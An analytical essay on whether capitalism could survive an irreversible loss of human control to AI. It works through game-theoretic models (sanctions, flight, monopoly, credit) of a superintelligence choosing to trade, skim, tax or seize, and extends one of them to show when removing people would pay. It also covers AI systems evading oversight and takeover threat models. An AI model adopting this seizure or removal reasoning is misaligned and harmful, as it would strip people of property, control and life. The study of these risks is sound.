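# Whether a market economy could survive an irreversible loss of human control to AI

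## What the argument claims and what it assumes

In a market economy, most goods are allocated through voluntary exchange at prices. Capitalism is a market economy in which private owners hold most of the productive assets, such as land, machines and companies, and use them for profit. Rose (2025) notes in *Advanced Capitalism and Advanced Democracy* that scholars have no agreed definition of capitalism, but the accounts she reviews all centre on market transactions, with property and contract as the building blocks.

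Markets do not produce these building blocks on their own. Somebody has to keep thieves away, make debtors pay and judge quarrels. From that dependence some people draw a strong conclusion about artificial intelligence, and in particular about superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. Their argument runs in four steps:

1. A market economy needs four conditions: secure ownership, enforceable contracts, courts that settle disputes, and customers.
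2. People and the institutions they run supply all four.
3. An irreversible loss of human control over AI could remove all four for good.
4. So a technology that could cause such a loss is incompatible with a market economy, whatever profits it earns first.

The last clause matters because the profits may well be large. James Miller's essay *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* argues that markets are steering firms towards the dangerous technology.

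In 1942 the economist Joseph Schumpeter asked "Can capitalism survive?" and answered that it could not. He expected capitalism's own success to gradually undermine it, as large firms turned innovation into routine and intellectuals became hostile. His argument did not depend on a technology that people could not switch off.

### The four conditions in one purchase

A baker who buys an oven on credit might pay a little now, borrow the rest from a bank, and repay the loan over five years out of bread sales.

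The baker's oven has to belong to somebody, and everybody else has to leave it alone. Rose, a property scholar at Yale, asks why people respect other owners' claims at all. She draws on the legal scholars Thomas Merrill and Henry Smith, who stress that a property right holds against everyone, including strangers, whereas a contract binds only its parties. The baker's ownership therefore depends on the restraint of thousands of passers-by who never agreed to respect it.

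The loan is different because the bank parts with money today in return for a promise. Rose compares such deals with the Marshmallow Test, in which psychologists offered small children a second marshmallow if they could leave the first one alone for fifteen minutes. In a later variant by Celeste Kidd and colleagues, children who had already seen the experimenter break a promise gave up much sooner. A bank that doubts it can collect has the same reason to keep its money, and without the loan nobody buys the oven.

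Now suppose the oven burns out in its second month. The baker blames the manufacturer, the manufacturer blames the wiring, and the bank still wants its instalment. Someone with no stake in the deal has to establish the facts and make a ruling that all three will obey. Economists call it third-party enforcement when an outsider, usually a court backed by a state, upholds rights and contracts in this way.

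Finally, a market economy needs buyers with money of their own to spend. The Mint opinion piece *AI isn't just another tech revolution* traces this condition to Henry Ford's assembly line, and argues that since then demand under capitalism has come from paying people enough to buy what is produced. If AI enriches shareholders and pushes employees out of work, demand may have to come from a basic income funded by taxes on capital.

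Small-scale trade needs all this less than premise 1 suggests. Neighbours and workmates who deal with one another repeatedly keep their bargains for fear of gossip and retaliation, and a village baker could probably sell bread on credit without a court nearby. But Rose points out that such dealings do not add up to large-scale capitalism, in which strangers must trust that others will respect their property and keep their agreements. Without courts, bank loans would probably disappear long before the baker's sales. Premise 1 is therefore stronger as a claim about capitalism than as a claim about trade. Economic theory tends to hide this need for enforcement. *The Origins of State Capacity* notes that the Arrow-Debreu model, the standard mathematical account of a complete market economy, implicitly assumes a government that enforces contracts flawlessly.

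### Weingast's dilemma

A state strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to take it, which the political scientist Barry Weingast identified as the basic dilemma of market economies. Police who can make the baker hand the oven to the bank can also seize it for the government. *Federalism, Chinese Style*, a 1994 working paper by Weingast, Qian and Montinola, lists ways a government can take property, including confiscation, crushing taxes and printing money. It adds that the damage begins before the government takes anything, because people who expect to lose their returns, such as a baker deciding whether to order an oven, hold back effort, investment and information.

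In *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, Weingast (1995) proposed limited government as the remedy, meaning political institutions that credibly commit the state to honouring economic and political rights. He credited federalism, the division of power between central and local governments, with much of the rise of England in the 18th century and of the United States in the 19th.

China was the awkward case, because its economy had grown by about nine per cent a year for fifteen years without secure private property, a commercial code or independent courts. Weingast and colleagues explained this by decentralisation, which gave local governments control over their own economies and made the reforms hard for Beijing to reverse. If they are right, the four conditions are functions that something has to perform, and Western legal forms are only one way of performing them. That makes premise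 1 slightly less strict. It also shows that the substitutes all limited the strongest party.

A misaligned superintelligence, one that pursues aims its owners or society did not intend, would make the dilemma harsher. Governments have a reason for restraint because they depend on the people they govern for taxes, labour and soldiers. An AI system that could do without people would lack that reason, and it is far from clear what would replace it.

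### Loss of control, sudden or gradual

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or overrule the AI systems that decide how resources are used. Official definitions are similar. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It also quotes the International AI Safety Report, which describes AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". This excludes cases where a handful of executives or generals still command the systems. Everyone else may be ruined in such a case, but the problem is then a dictatorship that uses AI, not a loss of human control.

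*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed the existing definitions, found no consensus that policymakers could use, and proposed its own scale. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises that scale using two measures, severity and persistence. A "deviation" is low on both. "Bounded" loss of control is severe, but people can still end it. The argument applies only to "strict" loss of control, which is severe and lasting.

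A loss is irreversible when no later decision, payment or court order by people can undo it. If a thief takes a bakery's oven, a court can order its return, and if the oven burns, an insurer can pay for another. Even if a government confiscates the bakery, a later government can give it back. All these remedies need an institution that still works after the loss, and an irreversible loss of control removes the institution along with the oven. Experts disagree widely about whether anything like this will happen. According to ASIS's *2026 International Safety Report*, a summary of this year's International AI Safety Report, some call loss of control implausible and others think it likely enough to take seriously, while regaining control could be expensive or even impossible. The argument assumes it would be impossible, since an economy can recover from an expense.

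Humans could lose control to AI suddenly or gradually. Older writing on AI risk mostly described a threshold, which *Signals in the Noise* (2026) summarizes as the view that a sufficiently capable system either remains under human control or does not. In a sudden takeover, a market economy would lose ownership, contracts, courts and customers all at once. In gradual disempowerment, which *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes, AI replaces people step by step in the economy, culture and the state, and people lose their influence without any seizure of power, possibly while the courts stay open.

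Loss of control can be active or passive, a distinction that is easy to confuse with how fast control is lost. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* takes the distinction from the International AI Safety Report. In active loss of control, AI systems work around or against human oversight. In passive loss of control, people hand over important decisions themselves, because their competitors do so or because they trust the AI. For example, a bakery might let an AI system choose its suppliers, then its prices, then its lender, without resisting and while hardly noticing the change. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control as the setting and getting of goals. By that definition, people can lose some control to systems far below superintelligence, and have long been able to.

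*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual loss of control for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose ground. Mass unemployment or political revolt might well interrupt it. Evidence against either the sudden or the gradual route does little to rule out the other. For example, a model in which AI systems prefer trade to theft is relevant to sudden takeover, but it does not settle whether people will still earn anything once machines do the work.

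### Four things that "capitalism ends" can mean

People who say AI could end capitalism often mean different things. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on AI and inequality, distinguishes two possibilities. AI might kill all humans, or it might change things so much that normal property relations lose their meaning. The second possibility covers several distinct situations.

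In the first outcome, people are dead and the bakery has been scrapped or stands empty. In the second, people are alive but have no rights. The baker still bakes, and an AI system takes as many loaves as it likes, perhaps leaving enough for the baker to carry on. In the third, AI systems trade among themselves. They may have prices, contracts and courts, but no person takes part, and presumably nobody sells bread. This outcome is possible whether people are alive or dead.

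The fourth outcome is the hardest to recognise for the people living in it. Legal forms remain, but people decide nothing. The baker holds the title to the bakery and receives a monthly payment, but AI systems run the business, lend to it, judge its disputes and write the rules, and no person can overrule them.

| Outcome | Does production continue? | Does trade continue? | Do people own and decide anything? |
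|---|---|---|---|
| People are dead | Perhaps, by machines | Perhaps, among machines | No |
| People live without rights | Yes | Perhaps, on sufferance | No secure ownership, few decisions |
| AI systems trade among themselves | Yes | Yes | No part in that economy |
| Legal forms persist, people decide nothing | Yes | Yes | They own on paper and decide nothing |

The definition of capitalism at the start does not require the owners to be human. If AI systems can count as private owners, an economy of AI firms trading at a profit is capitalist, and the conclusion in step 4 is false for that economy. This would not reassure anyone who fears the outcome, so the argument is better read as a claim about a market economy in which people are the owners and make the decisions.

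*Post-AGI Economies* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that money would make up for the lost decisions in the fourth outcome. A classic theorem of welfare economics states that, under certain assumptions, markets can reach any efficient distribution of goods after the right transfers of wealth. The paper adds autonomy rights to the model and finds an obstacle to this result when transfers of wealth cannot substitute for some of those rights. For example, the baker could receive a generous monthly payment and still lack the power to refuse.

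### The assumption that only people can supply the conditions

Premise 2 is true today, but step 4 also requires that nothing other than people could supply the four conditions. If something else could, removing people from the job would not remove the conditions. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents, systems that act over many steps with little supervision, to become subjects of law and to use contracts and courts, and considers that they may also come to make and enforce law. An AI court might handle the case of the burnt-out oven faster and more fairly than a human one.

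This is a good objection to the claim that trade must end, but a weaker one to the claim that people would lose their place in it. Ownership depends on non-owners respecting it. If AI systems become the strongest non-owners, people's property is secure only if those systems respect human titles, and a well-run court among machines would not guarantee that. The essay *Give AIs a stake in the future* accepts that humanity's whole stake depends on today's laws, contracts and property rights surviving, but argues that AI systems will uphold them if doing so is in their interest. It compares them with working taxpayers who give a large share of their income to retirees they have never met, because paying is easier than becoming an outlaw. A reader's reply objects that governments have so far needed people as their power base, and that groups which lost all economic power but kept political power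 seem rare or nonexistent. The objection looks strong to me on incentives alone, because retirees vote and taxpayers expect to grow old.

### From "could remove" to "incompatible"

Step 4 also infers an impossibility from a possibility. A fire could destroy a bakery, but that doesn't make ovens incompatible with baking. The inference is stronger when the loss is irreversible, because a permanent loss needs to happen only once. If the chance of it stays at one per cent every year, the chance of avoiding it for a century is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 37 per cent, and keeps shrinking towards zero over longer periods. But if the risk starts at one per cent and halves each year, the chance of avoiding the loss forever is about 98 per cent. "Incompatible" therefore fits a steady risk much better than one that people reduce quickly, so whether the word is justified depends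 largely on whether anyone has the means and the motive to reduce the risk.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, think that writers on the far future underestimate the institutions that kept liberal societies going despite earlier predictions of crisis. That record is a reason to expect these institutions to correct problems while people still run them. It is weaker evidence about what would happen after an irreversible loss of control, because past corrections depended on voters, judges and competitors who could still act.

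Another gap in the step is that an AI system able to abolish property might not want to. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, assumes a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight and argues that the worst outcome still requires that people cannot punish it, that they cannot flee to a rival, and that it cares little about the future.

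## Models of trade with a party too strong to punish

Thompson's claim comes from four small games between a superintelligence and the people whose goods it wants. The games belong to an older line of economics about parties who can take goods instead of paying for them. The simplest model in that line produces order without trade, law or promises.

### Order without property

The textbook model of a market starts with a list of who owns what. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) replaces that list with a ranking of who is stronger than whom. A stronger person can take anything a weaker person has. The model assumes that taking uses up no resources, everyone knows the ranking, nobody forms gangs, and each person can consume only so much. A division of the goods is a "jungle equilibrium" if nobody wants anything they are strong enough to take.

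Such a division always exists, because the strongest person can pick first, the next strongest can pick from what remains, and so on. Suppose Ada is stronger than Ben, Ben is stronger than Cleo, and there are three houses. Ada and Ben both like the river house best. The hill house is Ben's second choice and Cleo's first. Ada takes the river house, Ben takes the hill house, and Cleo gets the house by the road. Ben would prefer Ada's house and Cleo would prefer Ben's, but neither can take it from its stronger owner, so nobody moves.

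This outcome is also efficient in the economist's sense, because any reshuffle that pleased Cleo or Ben would hurt someone stronger. It can also look like a market outcome. If the river house has the highest price and the road house the lowest, nobody trades, because none of the three can afford a house they would prefer to their own. Someone who saw only the houses and their prices might think Ada had her house because she was rich, not because she was strong.

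But Ben keeps the hill house only as long as Ada, the one person able to take it, does not want it. He has no property right like Rose's, which holds against everyone. Order and efficiency are therefore poor evidence that property exists. An economy dominated by AI systems could be orderly and efficient while people kept only what no AI system had a use for.

In closing remarks under his own initials, Rubinstein calls the paper a rhetorical exercise and does not recommend the jungle. He asks audiences to imagine the first lecture at the University of the Jungle, where students learn to admire coercion through the same theorems that lead students elsewhere to admire markets.

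The result depends on limited appetites. If Ada could enjoy any number of houses, she would take all three. Piccione and Rubinstein set this case aside as uninteresting, but it is the one people worry about with AI. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans 2018) adds a paperclip-making AI to the jungle, based on a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If the AI is stronger than every human and can always use more resources, it takes everything in the only equilibrium.

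The basic jungle model also starts with a fixed supply of goods. Piccione admits that production is a problem for the model, since it is unclear how firms would operate where "ownership is not defined". Production also gives the weak some leverage over the strong, because the weak can choose to work less. The outcomes of Thompson's games depend on how much leverage they have.

### Punishment and flight

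In Thompson's games the superintelligence wants to make paperclips, for which it needs zinc. People own the zinc.

In the sanctions game, people can still punish the AI. The AI moves first and either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, people either do nothing or punish it by recovering the zinc and imposing a penalty, such as a fine or a limit on its electricity. The AI does best if it steals and goes unpunished, less well if it trades, and worst if it steals and is punished. People do best if the AI trades. After a theft, they lose H if they do nothing and C if they punish.

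Economists solve such a game backwards from the last move. People will punish only if C is smaller than H, meaning that they lose less by punishing than by tolerating the theft. The AI foresees their choice, so it buys the zinc if they would punish and steals it if they would not.

Where punishment is credible, the result is ordinary trade under a government, except that petty theft can continue. If every recovery costs 50, an AI that steals 40 at a time is never punished. Thompson accepts this and compares it to societies that tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would cost too much. A government could punish small thefts at a loss to build a reputation, but reputation has no effect in a game played only once. Salib and Goldstein's game between people and AI systems likewise depends on rights that courts can enforce, so neither game covers a superintelligence that no court can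 reach.

The flight game drops the courts. Several equally strong AI systems each dominate a territory, none can rob another, and the game repeats forever. In each period the local AI trades, steals everything, or skims, which means taking only part. People then stay, attempt a useless punishment, or move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. The AI's payoffs in one period, from best to worst, are:

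- S, from stealing everything
- T, from skimming
- s, in every period after people have left
- E, from trade

People prefer trade to having the AI skim from them, being skimmed to living under the rival, and living under the rival to losing everything. Thompson assumes that they leave for good after one full theft. The AI can therefore take everything once and get little for many years afterward, or skim a moderate amount steadily, and it chooses to skim if it is patient enough.

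The AI never pays for anything in this game, because trade is its worst option. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft", in which competition reduces how much the AI takes. Competition has this effect only if a rival would take less than the local thief. If the rivals agreed to take everything, people would gain nothing by moving. Moving also helps some people more than others, since a programmer can leave with a laptop but the owner of a zinc mine can't take the mine.

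### A monopolist with a reason to hold back

If the AI systems collude, or one outgrows the rest, people have no competing system to turn to. Thompson's argument for this case comes from the economist Mancur Olson. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), Olson asked why people in 1920s China apparently preferred Feng Yu-hsiang, a warlord who taxed them year after year, to roving bandits who robbed them and left.

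Olson argued that a roving bandit takes everything, since the next bandit would take whatever he left behind. A stationary bandit, who has driven the others off, does better by taking a regular share, because his victims then have a reason to plant, build and save, which leaves him more to tax next year. Olson called the ruler's stake in this output an encompassing interest. It can even give a ruler reason to provide public goods. A ruler who collects a third of every rise in national income gains from spending on roads or order as long as each extra unit spent adds more than three units of income.

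The same interest leads an autocrat to raise taxes until any higher rate would bring in less revenue. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) proves that a ruling majority stops at a lower rate, because its members also earn a living in the market and lose income directly when output falls. An AI that draws no wages or profits from human work has no such reason to stop early. Olson disliked the word "predatory" for such autocrats and compared them to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, unlike a wolf hunting elk. The comparison is a good one, although it leaves out that ranchers also send cattle to slaughter.

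In Thompson's monopoly game, people have no moves. They influence the AI only by producing less after it has seized everything. The AI can trade for E in each period, tax for T in each period, or seize S now and then collect s in every later period. The payoffs are again ranked S > T > s > E, so the AI never trades. Whether it taxes or seizes depends on its discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff one period ahead is worth today.

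Taxing forever is worth T + δT + δ²T and so on, which sums to T / (1 − δ). Seizing is worth S + δs / (1 − δ). The AI taxes if

T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives T ≥ S − δS + δs, and rearranging gives

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The left side of the inequality is the discounted value of the output that seizing destroys, and the right side is the extra amount the AI gains today by seizing. The flight game produces the same inequality, with departure in place of idleness.

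Suppose the AI can either seize S = 100 now and get s = 10 in each later period, or collect T = 30 in tax every period. It taxes if its discount factor δ is at least 70/90, or about 0.78. At δ = 0.9, taxing is worth 300 and seizing is worth 190, so people keep part of what they make. At δ = 0.5, taxing is worth 60 and seizing is worth 110, so the AI takes everything.

How demanding the 0.78 threshold is depends on how long people take to cut back after a seizure, since that is the length of a period in the game. If they take a year, the threshold is not very demanding, because most investors value next year's money at far more than 78 per cent of this year's. If they take ten years, and the payoffs keep the same proportions, the threshold is about 0.975 a year.

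The threshold also depends on S, the size of the first haul. A tax takes a share of each period's output, while a seizure can also take accumulated wealth such as buildings, machines and stocks of metal. If S is raised to 1,000 and the other figures stay the same, the threshold rises to 0.98. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 would then seize, because seizure would be worth 1,090 to it and taxation only 300.

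Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient because it has no natural lifespan and can restore itself from backups. I find this less reassuring than he does, because a long-lived AI can still be insecure. Olson's rulers turned into roving bandits when they expected to lose power, however patient they were by temperament. If an AI values the next period at 0.99 of the present one but sees only a 75 per cent chance of still being in charge, its effective discount factor is about 0.74, and it seizes rather than trades. An AI that expects a rival or a newer model to displace it is in roughly that position.

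Some AI safety researchers want to build AI systems that care only about the short term, on the theory that such systems would have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because in his game a short-sighted monopolist seizes everything. However, his game assumes that the AI is already a monopolist, which the proposal is meant to prevent.

Thompson also suggests that the AI might limit itself by announcing a fixed tax schedule or promising due process, so that people would invest more. Olson thought that an autocrat's promises could never be completely credible, because no judge in the country can overrule him. He found no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers in history who kept respecting their subjects' property and contracts.

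### Refusing to produce until paid

Thompson's last game also removes the encompassing interest. The AI meets people only once, perhaps because many AI systems have weak claims to the same zinc, so it has no future take to protect.

People move first this time. They either produce a large stock of zinc for sale or make just enough for their own use. If they produce the large stock, the AI can steal it, buy it or ignore it. It would steal it, so people make only enough for themselves. The AI can then steal that small amount, ignore people, or pay in advance for zinc they will produce later. If they take the money and produce nothing, the AI takes whatever they have.

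The AI gains most from stealing a large stock (S), followed by trading (E), ignoring people (I), and stealing from people who have almost nothing (s). People do best when they trade, followed by being left alone with a large stock, being left alone with a small one, losing a small stock, and losing a large one. The AI pays in advance if β ≥ I/E, where β is its discount factor between paying and receiving the zinc. For example, with E = 20 and I = 15, it pays if β is at least 0.75. If β is lower, it ignores people, who get by on their own.

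Thompson adapts a game from Peter Leeson's work on producers who dealt with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. In the game, the parties trade even though no court enforces their agreements. Economists call trade self-enforcing when each side would lose more by cheating than it would gain.

I think this is the most fragile of the four results, partly because Thompson changes the ranking of the payoffs. In the flight and monopoly games, the AI gets less from trade than from robbing people who have cut back, while in the credit game it gets more. The amount the AI can steal need not be the same in both cases, since people who produce only for themselves may leave less to steal than people whom an AI has already robbed. But with the earlier ranking, the AI would rob the subsistence producers instead of paying them, and the trade would vanish.

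The AI can also take back its payment, whether food, machines or electricity. In a single encounter it has no reputation to lose, so only the rule that the game ends on delivery prevents this.

The strike also requires that people can feed themselves while refusing to produce a surplus, and that nobody can force them to work. Slave-owners have long used violence to overcome such refusals, but the credit game does not give the AI that option.

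### Which of these outcomes is trade

| Game | When the AI holds back | What it does | Is it trade? | What people keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Punishing costs people less than the theft | Buys the zinc | Yes | Property that a government enforces |
| Flight | The AI is patient and a rival takes less | Skims | No | Enough to stop them leaving |
| Monopoly | δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s) | Taxes | No | Enough to keep them working |
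| Credit | β ≥ I/E | Pays in advance | Yes | The payment, if the AI leaves it alone |

Production continues in all four models. People whom an AI skims from or taxes could presumably keep trading with one another, as subjects did under kings. A baker might notice little beyond a heavy tax, but the AI would set the rate and nobody could appeal it.

Thompson acknowledges that restrained taking can include enslavement. He writes that it fits the monopoly game, with the AI as a rational slave-owner who provides food, healthcare and schooling when they raise output. The game therefore supports his claim that even a misaligned monopolist may avoid gratuitous destruction. It doesn't support the idea that people would still own or decide anything, and a capitalism with human owners requires people to do both.

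### When the land is worth more than the people

The stronger party has reason for this restraint only if human output is worth having. Olson himself argued that hunter-gatherer bands had little or no reason to keep slaves, because captives could not produce enough beyond their own needs to make guarding them worthwhile.

Thompson's monopolist can trade, tax or seize, but it cannot get rid of people and use their land and energy itself. Suppose it could, and that doing so yielded R = 40 in every period. This option is an extension of the model made for this report, with figures chosen for illustration, and at first it ignores the cost of removing people.

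| Discount factor | Tax forever | Seize now, collect little later | Remove people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 110 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 190 | 400 |
| 0.99 | 3,000 | 1,090 | 4,000 |

Removing people yields the AI 40 in every period and taxing them yields 30, so removal is worth more at any discount factor δ. Patience therefore no longer protects people. At δ = 0.9, removal is worth 400 and taxing is worth 300. An AI that first seized the goods on hand and then cleared the land of people would get 460.

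If the AI takes losses when it removes people, patience makes it more dangerous. The AI gains an extra 10 in each period once people are gone. At δ = 0.9 that gain is worth 100 in total, so the AI would accept losing up to 100 in a fight to remove them. At δ = 0.99 it would accept losing up to 1,000. In Thompson's game, by contrast, patience makes the AI gentler.

If R were 20, taxing people would again be the AI's better option, and Thompson's reasoning would hold. The choice therefore depends on whether people yield more to the AI than their land and energy would yield without them. There is no evidence yet about either amount for a superintelligence. R would probably rise as the AI's machines improved, so a monopolist might tax people for decades and then stop needing them. But an AI unsure whether people might prove useful later has a reason to delay a step it cannot undo.

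Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He writes that it would have little reason to steal from them but might harm them as a by-product of its projects, much as a factory pollutes a river. He suggests that people could then pay it to stop, and that a larger harm would give them a stronger incentive to find a way to pay. They would have that incentive, but they would also need something to pay with. In the example above, they would have to hand over at least 40 in every period, but a tax that leaves them willing to work raises only 30. People facing death might well work harder than people facing a tax, but they cannot hand over the food they need to stay alive.

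### What comparative advantage can and cannot promise

Thompson responds in a footnote to the objection that human output would be worthless. He cites comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything.

Suppose an AI can produce either 100 kilos of zinc or 1,000 engineering drawings in an hour, while a person can produce either one kilo or one drawing. The AI gives up ten drawings for each kilo of zinc it makes, while the person gives up only one. The AI therefore gains by leaving zinc to people and buying it for anything less than ten drawings a kilo. In the same way, Thompson argues, a superintelligence with interstellar engineering to do would leave mundane work to people, and their output would become the tax base it wants to preserve.

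Both sides can gain from trade even when the wage is too low to live on. Suppose the AI can build more machines and make zinc for ten cents a kilo. It will then pay people no more than ten cents a kilo, so someone who makes ten kilos a day earns at most a dollar. If the AI also wants farmland and energy, its demand might push the price of a day's food to three dollars. The worker would then starve, despite gaining from every sale.

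Several writers on AI and wages have made versions of this point. According to the forum post *On comparative advantage and AGI*, no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any given level. People still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer of them than before the car. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, grants that two centuries of automation raised average wages, but doubts that this pattern would continue with a technology that could replace workers in every task.

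The post *Wages under superintelligence* describes how AI could outbid people for tools and machines if it produces more than they do with every unit of capital, in every task. People would be left with what they can earn with their bare hands, even while the total stock of capital grows quickly. The result depends on simplified assumptions, and the post also describes situations in which it fails.

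On the other side, *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people and AI, unlike horses and engines, are far from perfect substitutes, and so can specialise and trade. It also expects people to own the AI systems and spend the gains on things that other people make. This may be right for an economy still under human control, but it helps much less in Thompson's monopoly game, where nobody owns the AI. The post also concedes that higher wages are not guaranteed.

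Comparative advantage therefore gives a reason to think that T is above zero, so that people have something worth taxing, but it doesn't show that T is above R, which Thompson also needs. The textbook version assumes that each party keeps its own land and labour whatever happens, so the stronger party never has to compare the gains from trade with the gains from taking the other's land. A superintelligence strong enough to tax everyone could make that comparison.

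### An AI that cannot trust its own helpers

All of these dangers require an AI that is already too strong to punish. Gans argues that a resource-seeking AI might choose not to become that strong.

Gans's paperclip AI starts out with no power, so it can buy metal but cannot seize any. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AI systems with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. The paperclip AI therefore faces the same problem that people faced when they built it. A power-seeking helper would have different goals, would want more resources than the paperclip AI holds, and would soon be stronger. The paperclip AI foresees that the helper would take everything and leave no metal for paperclips, so it never switches the helper on.

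The paperclip-making AI can safely use research helpers that find better ways to make paperclips, because the helpers gain no power over it. All its resources then come from voluntary trade, and Gans concludes that its existence cannot make people worse off. If he is right, the economy stays in something like Thompson's sanctions game, where people can still punish a thief.

Gans acknowledges that his protection fails if an AI can improve itself directly and keep its original goal. Such an AI needs no helper, and the paperclip disaster is again an equilibrium. He leaves open which kind of AI is more likely. Thompson assumes an AI strong enough to control any helpers it creates, so Gans's protection does not apply in his games.

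The argument also requires the AI to be fairly sure that its helper would disobey. Suppose the AI can make 10 tonnes of paperclips on its own, 100 tonnes with an obedient helper, and none with a disobedient one. It gains on average from switching the helper on if the chance of obedience exceeds 10 per cent. Human developers have not solved the control problem either, and they keep building more capable systems.

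In *AI and the paperclip problem*, a short article for general readers, Gans (2018) suggests that the greater risk may be an old-fashioned one, in which a person builds an AI to acquire power and it succeeds. The paperclip AI's caution would not protect anyone in that case, because the person would have switched on the power-seeking AI directly.

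## Models of who owns and who buys when people are no longer needed

The outcome of Thompson's games depends on whether a stronger party will take goods by force. But people can lose their place in a market economy without being robbed. Most people live on wages, so they have less to sell and less money to spend if machines do their work more cheaply.

### Firms that lay off their own customers

A firm that replaces its staff with machines also removes some buyers from the market. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this old worry. Several identical firms sell in one market, and each decides how much of its workforce to replace with AI. Workers spend part of their income on what the firms make. In the basic version, the owners spend nothing in this market, so every layoff shrinks it.

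Suppose a worker costs 100 a year and an AI system that does the same job costs 80. Laid-off workers recover 30 per cent of their lost income from new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half their income in this market. Each layoff therefore cuts spending by 35, half of the 70 in income not recovered. If ten firms share the market equally, the firm that lays off the worker saves 20 and loses only 3.5 in sales, so it automates. The other nine firms do the same, and each firm then loses 35 in sales for every 20 it saves, which leaves it 15 worse off per job it replaced.

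The firms cannot avoid this even if they foresee it, because each earns more by automating, no matter what the others do. They would also break any voluntary agreement to limit automation. A monopolist would lose the full 35, so it would keep the worker. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task equal to the sales it costs other firms, which is 31.5 in this example.

The result is better for firms when AI is very cheap. If the AI system costs 30, each firm saves 70 per job while the market loses 35 in spending, so firms gain overall, before the cost of fitting AI into the business. Laying off a worker cannot reduce spending in the market by more than the wage the firm stops paying, so as the cost of AI approaches zero, the saving always covers the lost sales. The model gives a good reason to expect too much automation, but it doesn't show that automation must destroy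 profits. In its basic version, firms produce as much as before and sell it at a lower price.

### Other buyers

The money that firms save on wages goes to someone who can spend it. Owners can buy luxuries or, more importantly, more machines. This spending counters the claim that nobody would be left to buy, although Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that firms still automate too much when owners spend their income in the market.

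Governments can also spend. Fernando Borretti's essay *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (2026) describes a hypothetical government that orders missiles from an arms manufacturer. The money passes down to factories, smelters and mines, all staffed by AI. The government taxes every step and pays welfare to the unemployed, who spend it in supermarkets that AI also runs. People are still customers, but they depend on the government for money.

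AI systems might themselves be buyers. Economists usually count what people buy for themselves as consumption and what firms spend on machines as investment. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, drops this distinction and treats both people and machines as entities that absorb spending to maintain, improve or multiply themselves and supply something useful in return. For example, a robot needs electricity to work just as a baker needs food.

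*AI Agent Economics* (2026) reports experiments in which AI agents had limited resources and needed energy to keep running. The agents produced goods, exchanged resources and negotiated without economic instructions. Because the experimenters built in the need for energy, the results are little evidence of whether AI agents would develop wants of their own. But they suggest that an agent that needs resources to keep running can act as a customer.

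### A closed economy of machines

Suppose AI systems run a mine, a power station and a robot factory with no human staff. Each business sells only to the other two. The table gives invented figures for one year's sales.

| Seller | To the mine | To the power station | To the robot factory | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | – | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Power station | 40 | – | 60 | 100 |
| Robot factory | 60 | 80 | – | 140 |
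| **Total purchases** | 100 | 100 | 140 | 340 |

Each of the three businesses spends exactly what it earns, so all their output is sold without any person buying anything. If each business's purchases every year replace its worn-out machines and add a tenth to its capacity, all three can make and buy a tenth more the next year, and after 25 years the economy is nearly eleven times as large.

This growth requires machines that can make more than their own replacements, as well as enough ore, land and energy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes such a physical economy, which extracts materials, assembles robots, and builds factories, power plants and the chips used to train the AI that controls the robots. In its forecast, people help build the first sophisticated robots, so growth starts fairly gradually. People would have the most bargaining power in that early period.

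The machine economy could serve people, but it doesn't have to. In a 2023 model by Ely and Szentes, described in *An Economy of AI Agents*, AI can produce either consumer goods for people or copies of itself. In the table, all output goes into the machines. A human owner of the robot factory could spend some of the factory's income on bread, but the economy would then grow more slowly.

One objection is that investment only makes sense if somebody eventually consumes something. This is persuasive for human owners, since a family gains little from robots whose proceeds it never spends. But a government might want ever more weapons because its rival keeps adding to its own, and Gans's paperclip AI would always want more metal. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) also questions whether people would set all prices if AI systems could own property, and notes that physical output could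 grow explosively even if measured GDP did not.

Production needs buyers, but they don't have to be human. Of the four conditions in the original argument, customers seem the easiest to replace.

### Whether the machine economy would be capitalist

The three businesses' sales figures would be the same whether they belonged to three families, a government or AI systems. But if one owner held all three and planned their output together, the "sales" would only be transfers between departments. Whether the economy is still a market therefore depends partly on whether AI favours central planning.

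The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning could not work well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people who know their own circumstances. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that powerful AI weakens this argument by turning local know-how into data that headquarters can hold and by letting headquarters process far more data.

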